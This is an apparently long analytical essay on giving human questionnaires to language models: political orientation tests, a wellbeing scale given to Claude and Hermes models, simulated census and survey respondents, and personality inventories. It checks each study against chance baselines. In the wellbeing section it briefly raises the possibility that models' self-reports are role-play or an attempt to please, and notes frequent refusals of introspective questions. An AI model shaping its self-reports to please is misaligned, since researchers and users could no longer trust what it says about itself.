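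Rozado's other argument, that scores varied little between runs, is less convincing. He drew a new wording for every statement, so the effects of wording largely averaged out within each test. Röttger and colleagues kept one wording for all 62 statements, which let its effect build up. The two results are compatible because the direction of a model's lean is stable, but its exact position depends on how the researcher asks. Newer models seem steadier. Sakhawat and colleagues tested seven recent models with ten phrasings derived from Röttger's. Differences between models explained about 95% of the variation in Political Compass scores, and phrasing explained less than 1%.

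Forced choice is the harder problem, and Rozado accepts that the concern is valid. When Röttger and colleagues asked for a short opinion piece or a similar text instead of a multiple-choice answer, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements, and Mistral on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement. This one-way shift suggests a change in response bias more than a change in political views. Most of the affected social answers also moved in the libertarian direction, as they would under a general increase in disagreement if agreeing with most of those statements counts as authoritarian.

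*The Neutral Mask* (2026) takes the objection further and suggests that the left lean may be an artefact of the format, since the model it studied gave balanced answers to all 84 of its open prompts. But the format can't fully explain the lean in current chatbots. In a Washington Post investigation, described in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%.

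### A mild left lean in base models

If the base models' central scores were noise, other methods might find a lean that the tests missed. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) tried three such methods on a new set of 20 chat models and six base models. The first compared the models' vocabulary with two-word phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in the US Congress. The second used GPT-4o mini to classify the models' policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. The third measured how favourably the models wrote about 290 public figures.

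On three political orientation tests, the base models again came out near the centre, even though Rozado had included worked examples in the prompt to show them how to answer. Rozado's three other methods all found a mild left lean in the base models and a stronger one in the chat models. Rozado suggests that incoherent answers to the tests may explain why their results differ.

Random answers could hide a political lean. Suppose a base model had the same economic opinions as the average chat model of 2024, but expressed them in only one answer out of five and chose the rest at random. Its expected score would be −0.74. Over ten runs, that is little more than one chance SD from zero, too close to distinguish the model from a random respondent. This also undermines the comparison between base and chat models. Chat training may add a lean, or it may mostly make the model coherent enough to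 reveal an existing one, and Rozado leaves both possibilities open.

The three other methods need their own chance baselines. Rozado notes that the Democratic phrases, such as "health insurance", may be more common in everyday English than the Republican ones, so politically neutral text would also look slightly Democratic. A rater with a political lean could likewise make neutral policy recommendations look slanted. Still, the finding fits the evidence on training data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found between 1.7 and 6.3 times as many left-leaning as right-leaning documents in the open datasets it examined. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated at 0.88 with those of the models.

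### Current models near the centre

Most current models score far from the centre on these tests, and the exceptions show why an average score isn't enough. *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники* (Antipov, 2026) reports an experiment in which Unslop, a small lab, gave the Political Compass Test to 16 models, 30 times each. Fifteen models stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant, and reversing the statements barely changed their scores. The experimenter warned that the experiment wasn't fully rigorous.

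Grok 4.5 had an average economic score just left of centre. It consistently favoured free markets in about half of its 30 runs and consistently took the opposite side in the others, so the scores cancelled out between runs rather than within them. Neither the answers within one run nor the average of all 30 would have revealed this.

*PoliticsBench* (2026), which uses role-played conversations instead of a questionnaire, found something similar. Seven of its eight models leaned left. The eighth, Grok, averaged −7.8 on a scale from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal), which was not significantly different from zero, but its scores varied nearly four times as much as those of most other models. With 20 scenarios, its true average could plausibly be anywhere from about −22 to +7 (calculated), which is too wide a range to call the model neutral.

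The choice of test also affects where the centre is. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gave 66 models Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with candidates. All fell in one narrow centre-left region, closest on average to two centrist parties. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), by a team led by Chalmers University of Technology, compared about 148,000 texts from six models with the positions of Sweden's parliamentary parties. Five of the models usually ended up near the middle, while Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender. GPT ended up near the middle mostly by writing neutral, balanced texts. A model that took firm left-wing positions on some issues and firm right-wing positions on others could end up in the same place.

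## A wellbeing scale given to four models: totals near chance from answers that are not random

Psychologists often measure wellbeing with a questionnaire by Carol Ryff. Its 42 statements cover autonomy, mastery of one's surroundings, personal growth, relations with others, purpose in life and self-acceptance. Half the statements are reverse-scored, so answering at random has the same expected total as giving the same answer to every statement. In 2025, one language model's average score was within three points of that total.

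Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, gave the scale to Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Hermes 3.1, an open model based on Llama. Newer models have since replaced all four. The researchers left open whether language models can have wellbeing, and asked whether the answers would look random or coherent. They suggest that entirely random answers could count as one consideration against a model having any wellbeing to measure, so it matters whether a total near chance comes from random answers.

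### Chance scores and human norms

SPARQtools' *Psychological Wellbeing (42 items)* (2022), a scoring guide for practitioners, lists seven options from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"). Because low numbers mean agreement, the scorer reverses the scores for the 21 positive statements, such as "I like most parts of my personality", so that a high total means high wellbeing. Scores for the 21 negative statements, such as "I often feel overwhelmed by my responsibilities", stay the same. Totals run from 42 to 294, with a midpoint of 168.

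A uniform responder's answer to one statement has a variance of $(7^2-1)/12=4$, so its SD is 2. The total has a mean of 168 and an SD of $\sqrt{42\times4}=12.96$, and the average total over 20 runs has an SD of 2.90. A responder that gives the same answer to every statement also gets a total of 168, whether or not that answer is neutral.

Human averages are well above chance. MIDUS (2020), the documentation of a large American survey of midlife, gives norms for 4,015 adults. *Japanese version of the 42-item psychological well-being scale (PWBS-42)* (Sasaki, Watanabe and colleagues, 2020) gives norms for 1,027 residents of Tokyo. Each of the six subscales has seven items, so random answering averages 28 on each, with an SD of 5.3. The percentiles below are calculated assuming that human scores are roughly normal.

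| Subscale | US mean (SD) | Percentile of a chance score of 28 | Tokyo mean (SD) | Percentile of a chance score of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 37.1 (7.0) | 9th | 30.6 (5.3) | 31st |
| Environmental mastery | 38.2 (7.4) | 9th | 31.7 (5.4) | 25th |
| Personal growth | 38.4 (6.9) | 7th | 33.8 (5.6) | 15th |
| Positive relations | 40.6 (7.0) | 4th | 33.5 (5.7) | 17th |
| Purpose in life | 38.4 (7.0) | 7th | 31.8 (5.0) | 22nd |
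| Self-acceptance | 38.1 (8.2) | 11th | 30.8 (5.7) | 31st |

The American subscale means total 230.8 and the Tokyo ones 192.2. A score from random answering would therefore suggest poor wellbeing by the American means, but somewhat low, ordinary wellbeing by the Tokyo ones. Other versions of the scale need their own baseline. Abbott, Ploubidis and colleagues (2006), in *Psychometric evaluation and predictive validity of Ryff's psychological well-being items*, used a British form with six options and no neutral one, which has a chance mean of 147.

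These norms apply only loosely to language models, because Tagliabue and Dung reworded the statements that assume a human life. For example, "I enjoy personal and mutual conversations with family members and friends" became "I value engaging in mutual and thoughtful exchanges with others".

### Baseline totals and the spread between runs

The researchers sent each statement in a separate request that did not include the model's other answers. They told it to respond as itself, not as a persona, and allowed a brief explanation after the number. They ran the whole scale 20 times per model at a temperature of 0.7, and 19 of the Hermes runs were usable. The third and fifth columns are calculated.

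| Respondent | Mean total | Distance from 168 in chance standard errors | SD between runs | Typical SD of a single answer between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 170.3 | +0.8 | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 177.7 | +3.3 | 4.8 | 0.7 |
| Hermes 3.1 | 160.7 | −2.5 | 9.1 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 210.0 | +14.5 | 6.8 | 1.1 |
| Uniform responder | 168 | 0 | 13.0 | 2.0 |
| Always neutral | 168 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

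Sonnet 4 is the only model whose mean is indistinguishable from the mean produced by choosing answers uniformly at random. By American norms, a mean at that level would indicate deep unhappiness, even though random answering also produces it.

The spread between runs shows that Sonnet 4 wasn't answering at random. Its totals had an SD of 3.9 points, less than a third of the value expected by chance. Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7 also varied far too little for random answering. The evidence from spread is weaker for Hermes, whose SD was 9.1, because 19 random runs would have an SD that low or lower about 4% of the time. But its mean is also too low for chance, and the two results together make uniformly random answering unlikely.

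Each answer came from a separate request, so its random variation is independent of the variation in the others. The last column, the SD of a typical answer, is therefore the SD of the total divided by $\sqrt{42}$. Sonnet 4's answer to a given statement typically varied by about 0.6 of a point between runs.

A small spread between runs rules out a model that picks new random answers every time. It doesn't rule out one whose answer to each statement depends on some irrelevant quirk of the wording and stays the same across runs. The 20 runs would then repeat one set of random answers, and averaging them wouldn't bring the score any closer to 168. The score's distance from 168 should therefore be compared with the SD of a single random total, 12.96, instead of 2.90. On that basis, Opus 4 is only 0.7 SDs above chance and Hermes 0.6 below. Sonnet 3.7 is still 3.2 above, so its baseline is the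 only one that can't easily be explained this way.

### Neutral answers

Sonnet 4's result also fits a model that mostly gives neutral answers. Suppose a responder answers "neither agree nor disagree" 64% of the time and picks each of the two neighbouring options 18% of the time, whatever the statement. Its totals would have a mean of 168 and an SD of 3.9 (calculated), the same SD as Sonnet 4's. The only mismatch is Sonnet 4's average, which is 2.3 points (2.7 standard errors) higher. That difference is real, but it amounts to about a twentieth of a point per statement.

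Tagliabue and Dung report that most commercial models they tried refused the questions up to 80–100% of the time, which they attribute to training that discourages models from describing themselves in emotional or introspective terms. They therefore chose models that would answer, including some designed to express uncertainty about their own nature. They warn that this design may produce "artificially neutral responses", but think it still lets a model reason meaningfully about the question. They don't mention that neutral answers throughout add up to 168, which is also the average total for random answers.

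Sonnet 4 may instead have given definite answers that offset each other in the total, such as high scores for personal growth and low scores for relationships. The published totals can't distinguish this from neutrality, but Tagliabue and Dung have made the individual answers public. Counting how often each model chose option 4 and calculating the six subscale scores would largely settle the question.

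### The coherence check

The study did test for random answering. A run counted as coherent if, in at least four of the six subscales, the seven scored answers had an SD below 2. The idea is that someone who claims great autonomy shouldn't also agree that others easily influence them.

The cutoff of 2 is exactly the SD of a single uniformly random answer, so random subscales fall below it about as often as not. The pass rate depends on how the script computed the SD, which the paper doesn't specify. Counting every possible combination of answers gives these results for a single run:

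| Respondent | Pass rate if the SD divides by 6 (sample) | Pass rate if it divides by 7 (population) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform responder | 38% | 70% |
| Always neutral | 100% | 100% |
| Always "a little agree" or always "a little disagree" | 100% | 100% |
| Always "somewhat agree" or always "somewhat disagree" | 0% | 100% |
| Always "strongly agree" or always "strongly disagree" | 0% | 0% |

One pass is therefore almost worthless as evidence against random answering. Tagliabue and Dung concede that a random subscale could pass, but argue that the probability becomes "astronomically low" over six subscales, 20 runs and six conditions, with half the items reversed. They are right about a uniform responder. It would pass 20 runs in a row about four times in a billion by the stricter formula, and less than once in a thousand attempts by the looser one. (Reversing half the items doesn't contribute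 to this, because a flipped random answer is still random.)

The argument is much weaker for a model that hardly changes its answers. Sonnet 4's typical answer moved by only 0.6 of a point, so its 20 runs were nearly identical, and passing 20 times is not much more informative than passing once. A fixed but arbitrary set of answers has a 38% or 70% chance of passing, and if it passes the first time it will probably keep passing, just as a responder that always picks the neutral option passes every time.

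People who answer sincerely can also fail the check. In a footnote, the paper says that a respondent who answers 1 to one item in a subscale and 6 or 7 to all the others would have an SD below 2. This is true for six 6s and a 1, but six 7s and a 1 have an SD of 2.1 or 2.3, depending on the formula. A respondent with very high wellbeing and one exception per subscale would therefore fail, even though someone with no opinion on anything would pass.

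Human data offer a better standard than the cutoff. MIDUS reports an alpha and an SD for each subscale, which imply a typical spread of 1.2 to 1.5 in one person's answers within a subscale (calculated). The true figure is somewhat higher, because this calculation leaves out differences in how widely people accept each statement. Reporting each model's average item SD beside that range, the chance value of 2 and the neutral responder's zero would be much more informative than a pass rate.

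### Five changes of prompt

The researchers then repeated the scale with five additions to the prompt that shouldn't affect anyone's wellbeing. The first three told the model to put its reply in a code block, to end every sentence with a random mathematical symbol, and to add a flower emoji after every word. The fourth asked it to rate whether a fictional conversation between two people who feel insecure was suitable for a newspaper. The fifth told it to assume it disliked cats. The table shows mean totals, with the SD between runs in brackets.

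| Prompt | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | Hermes 3.1 | Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 170.3 (3.9) | 177.7 (4.8) | 160.7 (9.1) | 210.0 (6.8) |
| Code block | 190.6 (2.9) | 204.0 (4.5) | 165.2 (6.6) | 212.6 (4.8) |
| Mathematical symbols | 172.2 (5.0) | 194.1 (3.8) | 173.4 (8.1) | 194.4 (5.0) |
| Flowers | 175.0 (5.0) | 199.1 (3.5) | 182.9 (11.6) | mostly refused |
| Dialogue | 202.2 (6.9) | 198.7 (4.7) | 167.3 (10.1) | 253.1 (8.3) |
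| Dislike of cats | 198.0 (6.3) | 195.5 (4.2) | 154.7 (6.4) | 235.7 (12.2) |

Asking for a code block raised Opus 4's wellbeing score by 26 points. The dialogue raised Sonnet 3.7's score by 43 points, more than the gap between the American and Tokyo averages. Sixteen of the 19 comparisons with the baseline showed a significant difference.

These jumps are evidence against the scale measuring a stable level of wellbeing, but they are also evidence that some of the answers depended on content. Balanced keying cancels any general shift towards agreement, so a prompt that only made Opus 4 more inclined to agree couldn't have raised its total. Its answers to positive statements must have changed differently from its answers to negative ones.

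An arbitrary answer sheet could change with the prompt too, but its totals would land on both sides of 168. If each prompt produced an unrelated sheet, the average over six prompts would have an SD of 5.3. Opus 4 averages 194.8 over its six prompts and Sonnet 4 averages 184.7, which are 5.1 and 3.2 SDs above chance. So even Sonnet 4, whose baseline looks like chance, probably does distinguish positive statements from negative ones. (The evidence is weaker if the sheets for different prompts resemble each other.)

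Hermes is the exception. Its six averages have a mean of 167.3, almost exactly the chance value of 168, and all are within 1.2 SDs of chance, using the SD of a single random total. With the dialogue prompt, its mean and its spread between runs both fit a uniform responder. Only the coherence check distinguishes those 20 runs from random answering, and all of them apparently passed it.

Even that doesn't show that Hermes used the content of the statements. A responder could ignore them and favour the middle of the scale, choosing 4 with a probability of 24%, 3 and 5 with 20% each, 2 and 6 with 12% each, and 1 and 7 with 6% each. Its totals would have a mean of 168 and an SD of 10.1, matching Hermes on both, and it would pass the coherence check in nearly every run.

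The flower prompt gave Hermes the opposite result. Its mean of 182.9 is five chance standard errors above 168, but its coherence rate was only 66.7%. That rate is impossible with 20 runs but matches 26 passes out of 39, so it seems to combine the 20 flower runs with the 19 baseline runs. If all the baseline runs passed, as the 100% rates in other conditions imply, only seven of the 20 flower runs did. This 35% pass rate is close to the 38% expected from random answers under the stricter formula. Tagliabue and Dung advise caution about this condition because the service that ran Hermes produced many errors.

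The 92.1% for Sonnet 3.7 with the dialogue fits the same explanation. It corresponds to 35 passes out of 38, or 15 out of 18 for the dialogue runs alone. Random answering can't explain the failures, since the mean total was 253. The model may have failed some runs by giving very positive answers with a few exceptions, as described above.

### Whether the answers reflect wellbeing

Tagliabue and Dung conclude that the scale does not track one stable state of wellbeing. They do see another kind of consistency: answers within each condition were coherent, and some models' scores moved in the same direction whatever the change. They compare this to nudging a radio dial and landing on a different but fully formed station. Because the model answered each statement without seeing the others, they suggest that coherence may require "some stable internal reference point". They also say some effects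 may be statistical artefacts.

The shared direction is weaker evidence than five independent comparisons would be, because all five use the same baseline. If the six prompts gave six different totals in random order, the baseline would be the lowest one time in six, and all five changes would then appear to raise the score. The baseline was the lowest for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, but Hermes scored below its baseline when told to dislike cats, and Sonnet 3.7 did so with the mathematical symbols.

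All four models scored higher in a single run at temperature zero than on average at 0.7, by about 4 to 5 points for the Claude models and 18 for Hermes. The paper reports this as a significant change in the scores, but it could occur without any change in wellbeing. At zero a model gives its most probable answer to each statement, while at 0.7 it sometimes gives less probable ones. If the most probable answer to a positive statement is "somewhat agree" and most of the alternatives are less positive, the average at 0.7 will be lower even though the model's underlying probabilities are the same.

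An internal reference point could explain coherence without memory, but so could a habit of choosing middling answers, or a tendency to accept flattering statements and reject unflattering ones. That tendency could come from training and have nothing to do with how the model is faring. Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that stability across prompts would be necessary but not sufficient, and that independent evidence, such as behaviour or internal activations, would have to show that the answers weren't role-play or an attempt to please.

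The researchers place more trust in their other experiment, which compared what the Claude models said they liked with what they chose to read. Each model could move between four virtual rooms of letters, one of which matched its stated interests, so a model with no preference would do about 25% of its reading in that room. With no costs or rewards, the preferred room's share of letters read was 55% for Sonnet 4, 42% for Opus 4 and 26% for Sonnet 3.7. The order is reversed for the baseline wellbeing scores, where Sonnet 3.7's total was furthest from chance and Sonnet 4's was closest.

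## Census questions and simulated respondents: matching a population's averages without representing it

Some researchers use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, because questioning a model costs far less than recruiting people. Others survey a model to find out whose views it reflects, by checking which group's answers are closest to the model's. Both compare percentages, such as the share of "yes" answers, instead of a single total, and random answering can produce a convincing match here too.

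### Normalized entropy and the option labelled A

The American Community Survey is a yearly US Census Bureau questionnaire on topics such as sex, health insurance and employment. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 of its questions to 43 language models. They compared the models' answers with those of about 3.2 million people surveyed in 2019. The models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and all have since been superseded.

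They labeled the answer options with letters and recorded the probability each model gave to each letter as the next piece of text. If a model gave 70% to "A. Male" and 30% to "B. Female", they treated the model as a population that is 70% male.

To measure how evenly the answers were spread, they used normalized entropy. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, give the formula for a question with $n$ options, where $p_i$ is the share of answers going to option $i$:

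$$H=-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\log_2 p_i}{\log_2 n}.$$

The result is 1 if every option gets the same share and 0 if one option gets everything. Some calculated examples:

| Shares of the answers | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 1 |
| 60%, 40% | 0.97 |
| 90%, 10% | 0.47 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.68 |
| 100%, 0% | 0 |

People's answers have high entropy on some census questions and low entropy on others. They split almost evenly on sex, but nearly everyone answers "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past 12 months. The entropy of a given model's answers hardly changed from one question to the next. It depended mostly on the model's size, and larger models spread their answers more evenly.

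The explanation was a preference for the letter A. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rearranged the answers under the letters and measured each model's A-bias, which is how often it chose A minus how often it would with no preference. On a question with two options, A-bias is 0 for a model with no preference and 0.5 for one that always chooses A. All the models, including the chat models, had a substantial A-bias, and those with up to a few billion parameters chose A most of the time.

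The researchers suspected that the models favoured A because English sentences often begin with "A". They tested this by replacing the letter B with I, another common first word, and the small models then favoured I. People tend to choose options near the top of a written list, but the models still favoured A when it was further down.

A-bias can reverse a conclusion about whom a model represents. GPT-2 would appear to represent a mostly male population when the two options are in the census order, but a mostly female one when they are swapped.

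When the researchers averaged over the different answer orders, the base models' normalized entropy was close to 1 on every question. Two kinds of model can produce this result. A model that puts 90% on A, whichever answer is listed there, gives "male" 90% in one order and 10% in the other, which averages 50%. A model with no preference gives "male" 50% in both orders. Before averaging, the first model's entropy is 0.47 and the second's is 1. The small models were more like the first kind and the large ones more like the second, which is why entropy had seemed to rise with model size.

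### Why some groups look better represented

Suppose a model gives 50% to each answer on a yes-or-no question, while one group splits 60–40 and another splits 90–10. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the distance between two sets of percentages with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when they are identical. The model's distance is 0.03 bits from the first group and 0.74 bits from the second (calculated). It appears to represent the first group much better, although its answers contain no information about either. It is equally close to a group that splits 40–60, where the majority takes the opposite view.

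Among real groups, the models likewise appeared closest to the US states whose residents' answers were most evenly spread. The pattern also held in two collections of opinion surveys, one covering 60 American demographic groups and one covering 60 national populations.

Santurkar and colleagues reported in 2023 that base models best matched people who were moderate, on lower incomes, and Protestant or Catholic, and matched widowed people and those over 65 poorly. In that survey, the well-matched groups gave the most evenly spread answers in their categories, and the poorly matched groups the least. Choosing answers uniformly at random would therefore have produced the same ranking, which offers a simpler explanation for the finding.

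The explanation works less well for chat models. Their entropy varied much more between questions, so the content of the questions had some effect. But on average, every chat model's answers were still closer to uniform than to the census. Even GPT-4, whose answers were closest to people's, was nearer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions. On one opinion survey, three of the largest chat models didn't follow the entropy pattern until the researchers shuffled the options.

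The figure of 6 out of 25 may be too harsh on GPT-4, because KL divergence heavily penalises giving too much weight to a rare answer. If people split 99–1 and a model splits 80–20, the model favours the same answer as most people and is only 19 percentage points off. But its KL divergence from the people's split is 0.62 bits, compared with 0.28 bits from a uniform split (calculated), so it counts as closer to uniform.

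Chat models can also fail in the opposite direction. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) had GPT-3.5-Turbo answer as a member of various social groups. The model failed to match more groups on questions where people split more evenly, which are the questions where a uniform responder would do best. This is consistent with a model that puts most of its probability on one or two answers. Such a model would seem to represent whichever groups agree most among themselves.

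Similarity scores need their own chance baseline. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared models with human experts on security surveys. The models looked close to the experts on one similarity measure, but a chi-square measure showed large mismatches for most of the models. Scoring a responder that chooses uniformly at random on both measures would help readers judge what counts as close.

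A model can match a population's percentages without answering as people do. Tjuatja and colleagues changed survey questions in ways known to shift people's answers and in ways known not to, such as adding typos. Two versions of GPT-3.5 matched human opinions about equally well, but the changes affected their answers very differently. All nine models tested also changed their answers in response to typos or scrambled letters.

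Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tested combinations of answers. They had each model fill in whole census questionnaires, with its earlier answers included in the prompt, and trained a classifier to tell these from questionnaires filled in by people. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time for every model.

### Personas made from questionnaire answers

Choosing each answer with equal probability is an easy baseline to beat on a question where most people agree. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) used a harder baseline with the same average scores as the sample they studied.

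The study began with 826 copies of a personality test that GPT-4o had completed while playing invented young adults, so it includes no human answers. The test has 24 yes-or-no questions, six for each of four scales: extraversion, neuroticism, psychoticism (a tendency towards aggression and antisocial behaviour) and a "lie" scale meant to identify people who claim to be implausibly virtuous. Each scale is scored from 0 to 6.

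Five models each received the 826 sets of answers, wrote a description of a person to fit each set, and then retook the test as that person.

For the random baseline, the researchers calculated how often the original sample answered "true" to each question, then filled in 826 new questionnaires at random using those rates. If 40% of the original sample called themselves talkative and 40% called themselves lively, about the same percentages of random respondents would too. But random respondents who called themselves talkative would be no more likely than the others to call themselves lively.

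| Scale | Mean, original sample | Mean, random baseline | SD, original sample | SD, random baseline | Alpha, original sample | Alpha, random baseline | Alpha, five models' personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 2.26 | 2.23 | 2.79 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.95–1.00 |
| Neuroticism | 3.08 | 3.01 | 2.42 | 1.13 | 0.91 | −0.15 | 0.87–0.94 |
| Psychoticism | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.39–0.64 |
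| Lie scale | 5.89 | 5.89 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.02–0.97 |

The random baseline reproduced the average scores almost exactly, but its Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of how strongly items vary together, was close to zero. The models' personas almost always produced a far higher alpha. The exception was Llama 3.2-3B, with an alpha of 0.02 on the lie scale. This low value doesn't show random answering, because almost all its personas scored 5 or 6, so there was little variation to measure.

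The SDs support the same conclusion. With an average of 2.26 on six independent questions, the SD should be at most about 1.2. If each person gave either six extraverted answers or six introverted ones, it would be 2.9 (both calculated). The original sample's SD was 2.79, so it consisted almost entirely of complete extraverts and complete introverts. The personas were similarly extreme. On the Big Five Inventory, the extraversion scores of GPT-4o's personas had an SD of 1.49, compared with 0.82 in the large British sample described earlier.

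The baseline distinguishes a group that only has the right averages from one in which the right answers also occur together. Amidei and colleagues also suggest that the models consistently embody coherent personalities. The high alphas can't establish that, because copying the original answers would produce equally high alphas. The models may have copied them, because the descriptions often paraphrased the test. One described a character who "rarely stays in the background during social occasions", which almost reveals the answer to a question about keeping in the background.

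The Big Five Inventory was a better test because the descriptions weren't based on it. Scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.94 or more for extraversion and between 0.70 and 0.93 for neuroticism. But the questionnaires overlap, since both have items about whether the person is talkative and whether they worry.

Sets of personas can also have similar average scores but very different demographics. The original sample was modelled on a group that was 79% female, but the five models received only the test answers. Llama 3.2-3B made every persona a white heterosexual man, while about 90% of GPT-3.5's personas were women. Both sets had average personality scores fairly close to the original sample's.

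### Thirty-seven models and a statistical imitation

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, compared newer models with real people, using the answers of 263 Lithuanian employees to 68 items about their work performance, engagement with work and attitudes to change. They gave 37 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the profiles of 100 of these employees and asked each model to answer as each person. A profile had 11 facts, such as age, education and job role, but none of the person's answers.

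They also generated answers with a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that involves no language model. It works in three steps:

1. Count how often people chose each option on each item, and measure how strongly each pair of items goes together.
2. For each artificial respondent, draw 68 random numbers that go together in the same way.
3. Turn each number into an answer using the human percentages. If 30% of people answered 1 or 2 on an item and the next 40% answered 3, a number at the 50th percentile becomes a 3.

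The copula never uses the wording of the items, so it would work equally well if the questionnaire were in an unknown language.

The audit scored every set of answers from 0 to 1 on five components. Distribution measures how closely the percentages choosing each option match the human percentages. Correlation measures whether the same items are correlated as in the human data. Reliability compares alpha with the human alpha on one scale. Mediation concerns a pattern in the human data in which people with better attitudes to change are more engaged, and more engaged people report better performance. The last component covers differences between groups, such as managers and other staff. The overall score is a weighted average of the five.

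| Source of the answers | Distribution | Correlation | Reliability | Mediation | Group differences | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 100 people's real answers | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Copula built from all 263 people | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Copula built from the other 163 people | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| MiniMax M3 (best model overall) | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
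| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (lowest) | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Each item drawn independently from human answers | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

The copula built from all 263 people beat every model on distribution, correlation and reliability, but only matched MiniMax M3 on mediation and group differences. Because it was built from the same answers that served as the standard, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė consider the version built from the other 163 people a fairer comparison. That version still beat every model on distribution, but it was about level with the best models on correlation and reliability and fell behind MiniMax M3 on mediation and group differences.

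Even the fairer version had some advantage, because those 163 people make up 62% of the sample used as the standard. The models saw none of the human answers, but giving six of the models three real people's answers as examples didn't improve their scores.

The mediation scores are hard to interpret. By calculation, answers with no chain at all would score about 0.68, and independent random draws scored 0.67. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four other models scored zero because they made the chain four to seven times as strong as it is in humans. MiniMax M3's near-perfect score is higher than the 0.71 scored by the real answers of the people it was imitating, so luck strongly affects this component with 100 respondents.

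Scores for group differences have a similar problem. A random respondent gets the direction of a difference right about half the time, and independent draws scored 0.40, close to Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0.41. The ordinary copula ignores the profiles, so it can reproduce these differences only by chance. A copula that used the same 11 facts as the models scored 0.77 on people who weren't used to build it, well above MiniMax M3's score.

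The models' answers did reflect some of the relationship between jobs and attitudes. When the researchers changed a profile from manager to non-manager or the reverse, the answers shifted in the same direction as the difference between human managers and non-managers in more than 99% of comparisons, and by about the same amount on average.

But the models' answers varied too little. The standard deviation of one person's answers across all the items was 1.19, compared with 0.79 for the models. Uniform random answering would give about 1.6 (calculated), so these models erred in the opposite direction from the base models in the census study.

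One item shows how a model can match people's average answer without reproducing the differences between them. Thirty people rated "I don't like changes" from 1 to 5, with a mean of 2.07. GPT-5.4 mini, answering 20 times for almost all of them, averaged 1.99, but it chose 2 in 552 of its 560 answers. Other models varied more, but usually not in the way the people did. Across 31 models, the average correlation between a simulated person's answer and the real person's was 0.05. The models relied instead on a line in the profile about how relevant workplace changes were to the person, but that line had little to do with the real answers.

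A classifier could also distinguish every model's answers from real ones almost perfectly, but it did no better than guessing when the answers came from the copula. Even the independent random draws were harder to distinguish from real answers than any model's answers were.

### Which baseline to beat

The studies used three kinds of baseline, which are easiest to compare using two questions. Suppose 80% of people say they are both talkative and lively, and the other 20% say they are neither. Shuffling the human data keeps all the answers to each question but reassigns them among people at random, separately for each question. Drawing each answer independently at the human rates, as in the persona study, has nearly the same effect.

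| | Say they are talkative | Say they are one but not the other |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 0% |
| Uniform answering | 50% | 50% |
| Shuffled human answers | 80% | 32% |
| Copy of how the answers go together | 80% | 0% |

Uniform answering gets both columns wrong, shuffled answers get only the first right, and the copy gets both right. Each baseline is harder to beat than the one before only on a measure that uses the information it adds. On averages alone, shuffled answers do as well as the copy, and no model can beat either.

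The right baseline depends on the claim. If a researcher claims only that a model's answers depend on the content of the questions, the answers have to differ from uniform answering and from those of other responders that ignore content. A claim that the answers form a coherent personality also requires them to fit together across items better than shuffled answers do. If the model is meant to replace a human sample, it should do at least as well as a statistical copy of that sample built from other people's data.

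A model can do worse than such a copy without answering at random. In the 2026 audit, all 31 models tested for this tended to disagree with reverse-keyed items when they agreed with forward-keyed ones, which a uniform responder wouldn't do. The copy needs human answers to the same questionnaire. If nobody has taken the questionnaire yet, a researcher could still give it to a model but couldn't build the copula.

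## Personality and risk inventories given to 56 models: consistent answers that ignore the question

Anxious people tend to agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", while someone who agrees with every statement agrees with both. In June 2026, Meyer and colleagues used this contrast to test whether language models get different scores on the same questionnaire because they have different traits or because they favour different ends of the answer scale. They concluded that this response bias explains most of the differences.

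*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, first released in 2023, had already reported that models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted.

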